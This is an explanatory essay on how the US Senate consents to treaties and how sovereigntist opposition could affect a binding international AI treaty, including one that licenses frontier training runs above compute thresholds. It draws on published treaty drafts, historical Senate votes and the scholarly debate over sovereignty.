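# US treaty ratification, sovereigntist opposition and a binding international AI treaty

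## What a binding AI treaty would ask of the United States

A binding AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept legal limits on how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop artificial intelligence. The stronger proposals that researchers have published since 2023 would set up an international body that could refuse or stop individual AI projects. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so much of that body's work would concern Americans, and the United States would have to decide whether it could accept a body with the power to block American companies' projects.

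Under the Constitution, a president could ratify a binding AI treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A lasting current of American opinion, often labelled sovereigntist, also opposes international bodies and rules that bind the country beyond the control of its elected government. The United States has stayed outside the International Criminal Court and the Law of the Sea Convention, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private American plants. Ratification would therefore depend a good deal on what an AI treaty let the international body do and whose votes that body would need to act.

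### Training runs and computing thresholds

Companies train an AI model by using large numbers of chips to adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. One such process is called a training run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models, are called frontier developers.

Most proposals regulate training runs by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A computing threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but they explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict this before training it, so computation, which an inspector can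 measure, serves as a stand-in.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists compute thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in both President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and a California bill that the governor vetoed. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ covers only the largest developers, while one of 10²¹ would cover anyone who can run sixteen H100s for a day.

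The threshold also cannot stay fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a training run just under the threshold would produce what once took 27 times as much computation. Somebody therefore needs the power to lower the threshold after the treaty is in force. The Biden order gave that power to the US Secretary of Commerce. A treaty could give it to an international official or a council of governments, so senators would be consenting to limits that others could later tighten.

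### An application under a licensing treaty

Suppose a treaty requires an international body's approval before any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP can start, and allows that body to inspect the data centre and order a halt. This licensing treaty is a convenient test case because it is stricter than a reporting rule but milder than a ban.

A frontier developer in California wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a month's work for 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. It applies to a US agency, which forwards the application to the international body because the parties to the treaty are states. The application contains the training code, a description of the training data, the location of the chips and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors visit the data centre in Texas and check the chips against the declaration. Reviewers ask for test results on the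 company's previous model and find them worrying. The body withholds approval until the company has better safeguards.

If the international body refuses to approve a company's training run, it can do little more by itself, because it has no police and no authority over American courts. The United States has to act, since it has promised not to permit unapproved runs on its territory. A federal official, perhaps at the Commerce Department, has to order the company not to start and ask a federal court for an injunction if it starts anyway. The official needs a statute that makes unlicensed training unlawful. The company may sue, arguing that Congress cannot make an American business depend on a foreign body's decision. The president may think the refusal is wrong, or suspect that a rival government engineered it, and would then have to choose between enforcing it anyway, breaking the treaty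 and withdrawing from it.

Approval of the treaty happens once. Enforcement has to happen at every refusal, possibly under a president who opposed the treaty from the start.

The evidence behind a refusal would often be open to dispute as well. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, in which rewording a test question can change the result, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. Some want developers to show that a model is safe before they continue, while others look for tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. The first rule would let the body refuse the Californian company because of doubt alone. That rule is more cautious, but its refusals would be the hardest to defend in Washington.

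### Who decides in the published proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft, first published in November 2025, is stricter than the licensing treaty on the largest training runs. It prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Only runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are subject to approval, and smaller runs need none. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The ban would almost certainly cover an American frontier developer's next flagship model, unless the new international authority granted an exemption.

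For runs in the middle band, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be physically present at the facility and approve in writing before training begins. Either may withhold approval or demand changes. A technical body monitors the run and can order a pause. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, oversees the technical body. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

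This lets Washington block most new burdens but gives it little power to override refusals. It could veto a pause order aimed at an American company and block a lower threshold, although the head of the technical body can impose one for thirty days in an emergency. Nothing in the draft's articles on voting and training lets Washington overrule a Chinese inspector who declines to sign, and it could not raise the ban line without Beijing's agreement. American inspectors would have the same power over Chinese developers. That symmetry might make the arrangement tolerable to two governments that do not trust each other, but it is also the first thing an opponent in the Senate would quote.

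Protecting secrets is another difficulty. A developer's report must include all its training code and data, which the technical body's staff see under supervision. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up the American lead in AI and risks leaking sensitive information, but they judge these drawbacks smaller than the risk of human extinction. They also write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

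*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has much the same thresholds but a very different governing structure. Its council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (including the United States) and ten states elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower a threshold over American objections.

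Applications in this version go to the staff of a new international agency, which can deny a run or order a pause. A run counts as approved if the agency does not answer within thirty days, but the agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes. The applicant's government can appeal against excessive delay. The agency keeps information about a declared run confidential unless it finds a violation. An American company might well prefer this to having its plans shared with Beijing, but a senator would be more likely to notice that the United States could be outvoted. The drafters state that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

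Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which AI development above a computing threshold may continue as long as the risks stay acceptable. Developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development. At the time of the proposal, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union had such institutes, so American officials would help judge American companies. Their power to stop a pause would depend on the network's voting rule. If each of those seven members had one vote and a simple majority decided, the American institute could be outvoted.

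All these designs let an international decision apply directly to a single company's project. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher draft presents nuclear non-proliferation agreements as its model, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does not license American reactors. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stays closer to the nuclear pattern. National regulators would run their own regimes, which could include approval before training, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor them. A separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. In the Californian case, the refusal would then come from an American regulator under an American statute, and the international agency would check that the regulator was doing its job. This would transfer much less power, but it would also protect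 less well if one country's regulator were lax, since monitoring can expose a bad approval without reversing it.

The most recent proposal comes from the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly, in two articles for the online journal Just Security in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right, the common objection that no one could tell whether China was complying would be much weaker. The sovereigntist objection would remain. A treaty that requires reports and audits could leave the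 final decision to each government or give it to an international council, and the Senate would be considering a quite different treaty in each case.

### From signature to enforceable law

Whichever design negotiators chose, their text would have to pass through several stages before it could stop the Californian company.

A representative of the president first signs the treaty, which signals an intention to join but normally does not yet bind the country to carry it out. The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, which votes on a resolution of ratification. The resolution gives the Senate's consent and may attach terms, called reservations, understandings, declarations and conditions, that limit the treaty's duties, interpret them or add new ones. For a licensing treaty, senators might try to use these terms to exempt military projects or require a report on every refusal.

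Ratification is the president's formal act that binds the country. The Senate only consents to ratification, though newspapers often write that it ratifies treaties. A president who has the Senate's consent may still decline to ratify. Entry into force is the date when the treaty begins to bind its parties, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.

Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning American courts apply them directly. Others need Congress to pass implementing legislation, an ordinary law that makes the treaty's duties enforceable in the United States. A promise not to permit unlicensed training would almost certainly need such a law, with penalties and an agency to impose them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and for which Congress passed an implementing act in 1998. Their own draft gives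 each country only 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100s and move it into a declared facility. Unless Congress had legislated beforehand, the United States could breach the treaty within months of joining it.

"Treaty" has two meanings. In international law it covers any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. In American constitutional law it means only an agreement that goes through the two-thirds Senate vote, which is the sense used here. A binding agreement made without that vote is an executive agreement. If both houses of Congress authorise or approve it by ordinary law, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, it is a congressional-executive agreement. If it rests on the president's constitutional powers alone, it is a sole executive agreement, a doubtful basis for stopping a private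 company's training run. A political commitment is an international promise that is not legally binding. Scher and colleagues call their text an agreement and the book's website calls its version a treaty, but neither label determines which route an American president would take.

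## How the Senate consents to a treaty and how a minority stops one

The Treaty Clause in Article II of the Constitution gives the president power to make treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". When all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve a treaty, so 34 can block it.

### Why the framers asked for two-thirds

The framers of the Constitution already knew a similar rule from the Continental Congress, under which a treaty took effect only after nine of the thirteen states approved it. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, the draft that the Constitutional Convention discussed in August 1787 gave the Senate alone the power to make treaties. Some delegates wanted the executive to make them, and others wanted the whole legislature involved. Delegates from small states preferred the draft because every state would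 have an equal say. In September the convention divided the power between the president and the Senate, and then added the two-thirds requirement.

Two of the Federalist essays, which urged New Yorkers to adopt the Constitution, defend this arrangement. John Jay argued in *The Federalist 64* (March 1788) that foreign informants would trust a president, but not an assembly, to keep a secret. A president could act within hours if a lost battle or the death of a prince changed a negotiation. Senators would serve long enough to learn the nation's interests and pursue a steady policy. Jay also answered critics who wanted treaties to be as easy to repeal as ordinary laws. "A treaty is only another name for a bargain", he wrote, and no country would accept a bargain that bound it absolutely while Americans could drop it at will.

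Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist, no. 75*, was more suspicious of presidents. He argued that because a president serves four years and then returns to private life, a foreign power might tempt him with money or with help for his ambitions. He thought the Senate acting alone would command less respect abroad, and that the House of Representatives was too large and changed its members too often to take part. He described treaties as contracts between sovereigns that also operate as laws at home, so he wanted part of the legislature to share in making them.

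He was less comfortable with supermajorities, writing that any rule requiring more than a majority tends to subject the majority's will to the minority's. He thought two-thirds of the senators present was as far as the convention could safely go. Requiring two-thirds of all senators would have been worse, he argued, because a few absences could make unanimity necessary, and he pointed to the Polish diet as a warning.

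Some of this reasoning is out of date. Jay trusted senators partly because state legislatures would choose them, but voters have chosen them directly since the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913. Neither essay discusses what is now the main obstacle to any contested treaty, a disciplined national party that holds more than a third of the seats.

### From the White House to the final vote

The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, shows how a contested treaty wins the Senate's consent. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the procedure the amendment followed.

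The president sends the treaty to the Senate with supporting documents. An old rule keeps it secret until senators lift the secrecy, which they normally do at once. The treaty then goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can hold hearings. The committee may report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it may do nothing. The committee approved the Kigali Amendment by voice vote in May 2022, and *Senate Panel Approves Kigali Amendment in Bipartisan Vote* (Chemnick, 2022) reported that no Republican opposed it there.

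A treaty that leaves the committee goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations awaiting action. After a day's wait, the majority leader can move to take it up. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, did this for Kigali on 15 September, as the Congressional Record's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Kigali Amendment")* (2022) shows.

In principle, senators first debate the treaty's own text, which they can amend by simple majority. The other parties would have to accept any new wording, so the Senate often agrees unanimously to skip this stage. Schumer asked for that too. Senators then debate the resolution of ratification, to which they can attach reservations and other terms, again by simple majority.

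On Kigali, senators voted 96 to 0 for an amendment about China. The final resolution declared that China is not a developing country and required the Secretary of State to propose ending its treatment as one under the ozone agreements. Minutes later, 27 of those 96 senators still voted against the treaty.

Opponents can also prolong the debate. Supporters need 60 votes to end it through cloture, a motion that limits further consideration to thirty hours. The Senate voted 64 to 30 for cloture on the Kigali Amendment on 20 September. A treaty with 67 firm supporters always has enough votes for cloture, but the majority leader has to give up floor time that could go to nominations or bills.

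Only the final vote requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting to agree. Ninety-six senators voted on the Kigali Amendment, so 64 had to agree, and 69 did. The president could then ratify it.

Kigali was easier partly because Congress had passed the implementing law in 2020, before the treaty reached the Senate. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the environment committee, supported ratification in her *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022) because, she said, it gave the Environmental Protection Agency no new authority. A senator could say the same of a licensing treaty only if Congress had already passed a statute on training runs. Supporters might therefore do better to seek the statute first, even though that would take two votes instead of one.

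### Where a treaty can stop

Some treaties never reach the Senate, because senators can press a president to submit a treaty but cannot vote on it until the president does. Republicans lobbied President Trump during his first term to submit the Kigali Amendment, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). President Biden submitted it in 2021.

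The next obstacle is the committee chair. Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, held up the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for almost two years while he waited for President Clinton to submit other agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The Senate can take a treaty away from its committee, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Congressional Record (1997). It did so under an order that senators had agreed beforehand, so bypassing a hostile chair generally depends on a deal between the party leaders.

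Treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse when a Congress ends, so delay does not defeat them. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not voted by then, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. A tax protocol with Switzerland that carries a document number from the Congress of 2011–12 won consent only in 2019, by 95 to 2, as the Congressional Record shows. The protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO took 23 days in 2022 and passed by a nearly identical vote of 95 to 1, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

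Opponents can also block a treaty before any vote if 34 senators publicly commit to opposing it. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators signed a letter refusing to support any treaty in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress. If they had all held to it, no treaty could have won more than 64 votes in a full Senate. The UN disability convention failed that December by 61 to 38, five votes short (PolitiFact, *38 Republicans vote against ratification, but treaty could get another vote*, 2012). The signatories had objected to the timing, so they did not need to agree about anything in the convention. Senators could sign a similar letter against an AI treaty during negotiations, which would give other governments a reason to hold back concessions.

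### The defeat of the Treaty of Versailles

The Senate's best-known rejection of a treaty was that of the Treaty of Versailles, which made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson, who had done much to design the League, delivered the treaty to the Senate on 10 July 1919. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected most to Article Ten of the League's covenant. He read it as an obligation to aid any member under attack, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*.

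Lodge responded by attaching reservations. One let Congress decide whether to leave the League and made the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations if it left. The Senate adopted it by 50 to 35 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*), which was seven votes short of two-thirds, but a reservation needed only a simple majority. A simple majority could therefore set terms that a two-thirds majority then had to accept for the treaty to pass.

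Wilson rejected the reservations. On 19 November the resolution containing fourteen of them failed by 39 to 55, as most Democrats followed Wilson and voted against it. The Senate then voted on the treaty without reservations, and it failed by 38 to 53. The two groups of supporters hardly overlapped, so more than seventy senators had voted to join the League under one version or the other. In March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but it fell short of the 56 votes that the tallies in Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* imply it needed, and the United States never joined the League.

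An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose the last few Republicans needed for consent would vote for it only if the United States could overrule any decision to block an American training run. Some supporters might think this condition ruined the treaty, and China might refuse to ratify it. The president would have to judge in advance which conditions both these Republicans and the treaty's supporters could accept, and Wilson did not manage that in eight months.

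### Why the Senate approves fewer treaties

The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. By 1999 it had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. Between 1930 and 1999 it approved an average of just over fifteen a year, based on figures that Just Security cites.

The pace has since dropped sharply. After the disability convention failed, Foreign Relations Committee staff concentrated on treaties they thought could pass unanimously. The Senate approved seventeen of these in six years: four in the Congress of 2013–14, seven in 2015–16 and six in 2017–18. Most dealt with narrow subjects. Their great advantage was that the majority leader did not have to spend floor time on them.

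*An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* raises the possibility that the decline in treaties is partly due to the Senate's unwillingness to consent. Presidents seem to matter at least as much, judging by how many treaties they submit. George W. Bush sent the Senate well over 100 treaties in eight years, and it approved most of them. Trump had sent one, on fisheries, by the start of his third year in office. Just Security suggests that his administration may simply have given international agreements a low priority, but the decline had begun under Obama, so Trump's preferences cannot fully explain it.

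These figures cannot cleanly separate the two causes, because a president who expects to lose may never submit the treaty. Presidents also make most international agreements by other means. Only about 6 per cent of the nearly 16,000 that the United States concluded between 1946 and 1999 went to the Senate as treaties. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties. Unlike the seventeen treaties that passed quietly, a licensing treaty would need days of debate, a recorded vote and a president willing to use political capital on both.

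### The votes from January 2027

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Their caucus will have 56 members in the new Congress (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who do not belong to the party (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The other 44 senators will be Republicans.

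With 56 seats, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the floor, and they can defeat any hostile amendment if they stay united. They still need eleven Republicans, a quarter of the Republican caucus, to reach 67 votes, and one more for each Democrat who votes no.

Absences change the sum slightly. Two-thirds of those voting means that the yeas must be at least double the nays. If all 56 Democrats vote yes, x Republicans join them and a Republicans stay away, the treaty passes when

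56 + x ≥ 2 × (44 − x − a), or 3x ≥ 32 − 2a.

If all senators are present, x must be at least 11. If four Republicans are absent, x only has to be at least 8. A senator who dislikes a treaty but does not want to defeat it can therefore help it pass by missing the vote.

Senators who represent a small share of the population can block a treaty. The seventeen least populous states elect 34 senators and had 24.6 million people at the 2020 census, or 7.4 per cent of the national total. That is the theoretical minimum, and it would require an unusual alliance, since these states include both Wyoming and Vermont. A more realistic figure comes from the seventeen states that will have two Republican senators in January. Their 34 senators could block a treaty on their own, and these states had 74.7 million people in 2020, about 23 per cent of the population.

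Whether eleven Republicans would vote yes depends on the treaty, since Republican support has varied widely. Republicans voted 29 to 26 for the Chemical Weapons Convention (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*) and 26 to 13 against New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia limiting nuclear weapons (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 298*). The table adds the test ban, the disability convention and Kigali. Its last column applies each vote's rate of Republican support to the 44 Republicans of 2027 and assumes that all 56 members of the Democratic caucus vote yes.

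| Treaty | Vote | Republican yeas | Democratic yeas* | Share of voting Republicans in favour | Yeas in 2027 at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 74–26 | 29 | 45 | 53% | 79 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1999) | 48–51 | 4 | 44 | 7% | 59 |
| New START (2010) | 71–26 | 13 | 58 | 33% | 71 |
| Disability convention (2012) | 61–38 | 8 | 53 | 17% | 64 |
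| Kigali Amendment (2022) | 69–27 | 21 | 48 | 44% | 75 |

*Includes independents who caucus with the Democrats.

A treaty with the same level of support as New START would win the Senate's consent in 2027 with four votes to spare. With the level of support the disability convention had, it would fall three votes short even if every Democrat voted for it.

The last column is probably too generous. Six of the nine seats that Democrats gained in 2026 were held in 2022 by Republicans who voted for the Kigali Amendment, among them Susan Collins of Maine and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. The gains brought Democrats closer to 67 votes but removed some of the Republicans most likely to vote with them, so the 44 Republicans who remain may be harder to persuade than the 2022 caucus was.

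A Democratic president was also in office for all five votes. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he would be the one to submit any treaty before then. Republicans who would oppose a Democratic president's treaty might support the same text from him, while some Democrats might distrust it. If ten Democrats voted no, he would need 21 Republicans, nearly half of their caucus.

The subject of a treaty does not predict Republican support very well either. Kigali restricted what American chemical companies could produce, yet 21 Republicans voted for it. Many manufacturers were content with rules that Congress had already enacted. The disability convention was modelled on an existing law, the Americans with Disabilities Act, but only eight Republicans supported it. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, explained his vote against it by warning that overzealous international organisations would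 infringe on American society.

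## The sovereigntist argument and the replies to it

Inhofe's complaint was already old in 2012. Isolationists had made cruder versions of it for decades, and from the 1990s a group of American law professors and political scientists worked it into a systematic case. Peter Spiro (2000), in *The New Sovereigntists*, gave the group the name that critics still use. At its strongest, the argument runs:

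1. Lawful power over Americans comes only from the Constitution and from elections.
2. International officials answer to neither.
3. The powers of international bodies grow after a country has consented to them.
4. The United States keeps its promises, while its rivals break theirs.
5. The United States should therefore refuse to give international bodies binding authority.

Not every sovereigntist accepts the whole list, and some stop short of the conclusion.

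### Who may govern Americans

John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the constitutional version of the argument in Law & Liberty's *Debating Sovereignty* (2012), which presents ideas he developed with Julian Ku of Hofstra University. In their account, the American people are sovereign, and Congress, the president and the courts are only their agents, with the powers the Constitution delegates. The people control these agents through the separation of powers and federalism. An international body that regulated American factories would escape both controls.

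In *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, Jeremy Rabkin (2005), then a political scientist at Cornell, begins with governments' power to use force. Only governments may imprison people, he argues, and the first purpose of sovereignty is to keep that power under constitutional control. He imagines terrorists killing thousands of people while the UN fails to agree on a response. The victims' government could hardly tell its citizens that the decision was not its to make.

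John Bolton, who later became President Trump's national security adviser, argued in *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000) that "Globalists" had been advancing in one field after another while "Americanists" paid no attention. He thought this had weakened popular sovereignty.

Critics answer that the Constitution provides for treaties, so a country that binds itself is using its sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view of sovereignty in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In 1921 Germany had refused to let the Wimbledon, a British steamer carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to foreign ships. The court ruled against Germany, holding that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do something, because the right to make such promises is an attribute of sovereignty. Roger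 Alford (2012), in *Yoo, Cerone and Alford Debate Sovereignty in the Age of Globalization*, makes the same point by comparing treaties to contracts, arguing that governments negotiate the terms, attach reservations and can usually leave.

Germany is an awkward example because it signed the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion. Oona Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, accepts that unequal power can make consent hollow. That would matter less for the United States, which would be one of the two strongest parties to any AI treaty. She also sees a problem with who gives consent, because a president and the Senate could use a treaty to bypass the House of Representatives. A licensing treaty would mostly avoid this problem because it would need an implementing law, which the House would have to pass.

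These replies do not answer a narrower objection from Rabkin. He accepts that states can promise to limit even their use of force, but he questions whether they can give an outside authority the final say on when the limits apply. By his test, states could promise to permit no training run without specified safeguards if each government judged for itself whether a company had met them, but they could not promise to stop any run that an international body refused to approve.

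### Officials whom voters cannot remove

Yoo argues that international officials are unaccountable by design, because to be neutral they must be free from any single country's control. He compares them with the independent agencies of the New Deal, the federal expansion of the 1930s, whose officials the president could not remove. Critics could use that comparison against him, since Americans have lived with such agencies for some ninety years. But Congress can change an American agency's powers by passing a law, while changing a treaty requires the consent of the other parties.

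Spiro admits that powerful international institutions have accountability deficits, but replies that member states control them closely and that the sovereigntists reject even the possibility of making them accountable. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, think states have delegated very little power that would need to be held accountable. They looked for delegations large enough to threaten sovereignty and found only a few, chiefly to the European Union and the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate some function, but most often that function is settling disputes.

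The critics disagree with one another on this point. *Globalization and U.S. Sovereignty*, from Opinio Juris, describes a 2012 debate in which Spiro agreed with the sovereigntist John Fonte that transnational governance was growing. They differed mainly in that Spiro welcomed it.

Even if Guzman and Landsidle are right about existing bodies, their finding does little to answer the sovereigntist objection to a licensing body. Bradley and Kelley (2008) explain in *The Concept of International Delegation* that the extent of a delegation depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on its independence from governments. A body that could refuse a company's project, and whose staff took no instructions from Washington, would score high on both, so it would be one of the rare exceptions to Guzman and Landsidle's finding.

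### Powers that grow after consent

Rabkin cites the European Union as a warning. Member states created it by treaty, and its Court of Justice later claimed authority to override their national constitutions.

Hathaway disagrees with the sovereigntists but concedes much of this. She writes that unintended consequences are perhaps the most salient reason for tension between delegation and sovereignty. She cites research finding that the founding treaty contained neither of the court's two most important doctrines, which are that European law prevails over national law and that individuals can enforce it in national courts. Other scholars think national leaders knew what they were building.

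She also gives an example that binds the United States. Under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that the Kigali Amendment extended, two-thirds of the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them.

She answers that governments usually delegate because they want a body that can adapt, so they intend the growth in general even if some results surprise them. They can also protect themselves by attaching conditions, renegotiating or withdrawing. Congress can pass a later law that overrides a treaty in American courts, although this would leave the country in breach of the treaty under international law.

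Rabkin agrees that a government can repudiate a treaty it has made, and the disagreement is over how usable that right is in practice. Hathaway treats the right as the main reason delegation leaves sovereignty largely intact, but she notes that concern for its reputation may keep a country in a treaty it no longer supports. A new government may also be bound by a body that its defeated predecessor helped to create.

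### Promises that rivals might break

Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* (2021) that environmental treaties raise American energy costs while China bypasses the limits. He also argues that the Arms Trade Treaty would have no effect on exporters who never meant to obey it.

Spiro replies that most nations obey most international law most of the time, and that nobody would repeal homicide laws because some people commit murder. The analogy fails where one violation can do enormous damage. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, but secretly ran a vast weapons programme. A hidden training run might likewise give one government a lead that the others could not close.

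The United States has kept its international commitments less consistently than the sovereigntists suggest. Spiro recalls that it mined Nicaragua's harbours in 1984 and took little notice when the World Court ruled against it. A country can also keep its word more easily if it promises little, and Hathaway adds that the United States accepted the main UN treaty on civil and political rights on terms that made its commitment unenforceable.

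### Whether the United States can afford to refuse

Yoo and Ku propose three rules for containing binding international authority rather than refusing it altogether. They argue that courts should presume a treaty has no domestic force until Congress legislates, that the president should have the main power to interpret and end international obligations, and that the states should lead in carrying out agreements in fields they traditionally control. A licensing treaty with an implementing statute and a withdrawal clause could satisfy the first two rules, and the third has little to do with training runs.

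Rabkin went further in a passage that Spiro quotes, arguing that "the United States can afford to safeguard its sovereignty" because it is so strong and rich that others will adapt to its preferences. Spiro predicted that boycotts and lost investment would eventually force the country to follow international rules whether or not it had formally accepted them. He expected American states to stop executing juvenile offenders, and the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005. But Rabkin's prediction that Washington could stay out has held up better than Spiro's that it could not. Several states still execute adults, and the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026.

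Market power does not help much, however, when the danger comes from what another country does in its own data centres. Guzman and Landsidle point out that if every state must agree to each decision, only changes that leave no state worse off can pass. States also tend to leave others to bear the costs of security. Hathaway argues that delegation can therefore give a government influence over outcomes it could not control alone.

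The weakest step in the sovereigntist argument is the one from its premises to rejecting a treaty. A senator could accept every premise and still support a treaty if the risk from unrestrained Chinese AI seemed worse than the loss of control at home. A senator who thought that risk was small, or that American companies could keep ahead of it, would not have that reason to give up control.

### The Bricker Amendment

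In the early 1950s John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, tried to add part of this argument to the Constitution by amendment. He and his allies in the American Bar Association feared that UN human rights treaties would bypass Congress and the states and change American law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty, after lower courts had held that Congress could not do so without one. In 1950 a California appeals court relied on the UN Charter to strike down a law that stopped Japanese immigrants from owning land. Some southern supporters of the amendment worried that treaties would be used to end segregation too.

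Bricker wanted treaties to take effect inside the United States only through laws that Congress could have passed without a treaty. President Eisenhower opposed him, believing the amendment would cripple American diplomacy. The Senate rejected Bricker's wording by 42 to 50 on 25 February 1954. The next day, a milder text from Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, fell one vote short of two-thirds, at 60 to 31. George's text would have denied force to any treaty that conflicted with the Constitution and required an act of Congress before an executive agreement could become domestic law.

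The amendment that failed by a single vote was weaker than the one Bricker wanted. Even if it had passed the Senate, it would still have needed the approval of two-thirds of the House and three-quarters of the states.

Senator Bricker's side still got much of what it wanted. The Eisenhower administration had already promised in 1953 to stay out of the UN human rights covenants. When the Senate began consenting to such treaties decades later, it routinely declared them non-self-executing. Yoo and Ku's first rule would extend that practice to treaties in general.

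### The disability convention

The December 2012 vote on the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is a good test of how much the sovereigntist argument itself influences senators. The convention required little beyond existing American law, and its committee of experts could review national reports and make recommendations but could not issue orders.

The resolution of ratification went further by declaring the convention non-self-executing, reserving matters that belonged to the states, and stating that the committee had no authority to compel action and that its conclusions were not legally binding. These terms addressed nearly every legal objection a sovereigntist could raise, but 38 of the 46 Republicans who voted still opposed ratification.

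Some opponents surely meant what they said about sovereignty. Groves objects to human rights conventions because they subject domestic law to international rules, and even a committee with no enforcement power can criticise a country. But principle alone doesn't easily explain how Republicans voted on the Kigali Amendment. It extended the Montreal Protocol, under which other countries can outvote the United States, yet 21 Republicans supported it. One of them was Lindsey Graham, who had voted against the disability convention.

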